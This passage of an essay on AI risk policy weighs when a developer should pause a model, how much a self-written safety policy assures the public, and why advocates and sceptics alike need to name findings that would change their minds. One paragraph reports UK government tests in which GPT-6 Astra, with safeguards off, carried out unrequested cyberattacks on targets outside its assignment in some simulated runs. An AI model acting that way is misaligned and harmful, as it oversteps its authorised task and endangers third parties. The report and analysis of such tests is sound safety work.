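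A company might be justified in acting before it has proof of a risk, and in changing course when new evidence arrives. Suppose pausing work on a model costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if the model is at the Critical level. The pause is worth its cost if the chance that the model is at that level is above 2%. At 10%, the company should pause, even though the model is probably below the Critical level. If further tests lowered the chance to 1%, the company should resume work. If they raised it to 90%, the company might replace the pause with lasting limits on who can use the model.

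Astra's classification as Critical led to restrictions on its use but did not prevent its release. OpenAI wrote the rules and decided how to apply them. Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders have no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to change those rules. A commitment that a company can rewrite on its own gives the public less assurance than a law does.

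The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, but its results appeared only on 28 September, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support OpenAI's concern about the model itself, but they don't show how often the released version would do the same with its safeguards on.

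One case in which the concern proved justified can't show how often such pauses are false alarms, and it offers little guidance on how to handle the far larger stakes of extinction. OpenAI didn't need to count future generations to justify the pause, because the harm a serious cyberattack would cause was reason enough.

### Positions that no finding could change

It can be reasonable to think that no likely finding about the level of risk would change a particular decision, as with the $10 billion programme on the total view. But someone who thinks this should still be able to say what would change their mind, such as evidence that the programme doesn't work or makes the danger worse.

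People who can't name any finding that would change their warning lose credibility. If they would issue the same warning whether the risk was 10% or one in a billion, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a government learns nothing about the risk from it. The asteroid network's warnings are informative because it issues them only above a set level of risk. If advocates cite every alarming study but call every reassuring one irrelevant, officials may reasonably start to ignore both their warnings and the studies they cite.

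They may also fail to notice their own mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the $10 billion programme raises the risk of extinction by 1% of its current value instead of lowering it by the same amount. If the current risk is 1%, the programme still has an expected net benefit of $630 billion on the present-people view, so the government should go ahead. But if the programme backfires, the expected loss is $810 billion, including its cost. A review that could reliably detect the problem in advance would be worth 10% of that loss, or $81 billion. A government that thought no finding could matter would never pay for the review.

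Sceptics can be equally rigid if they demand proof before any action. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that decisions should depend on what is reasonable in the circumstances. Demanding proof is a worse problem when the risk is extinction, because conclusive proof that AI could cause it might come too late to act on. Sceptics who want to remain open to evidence therefore have to name an earlier warning sign that would be enough to justify action.
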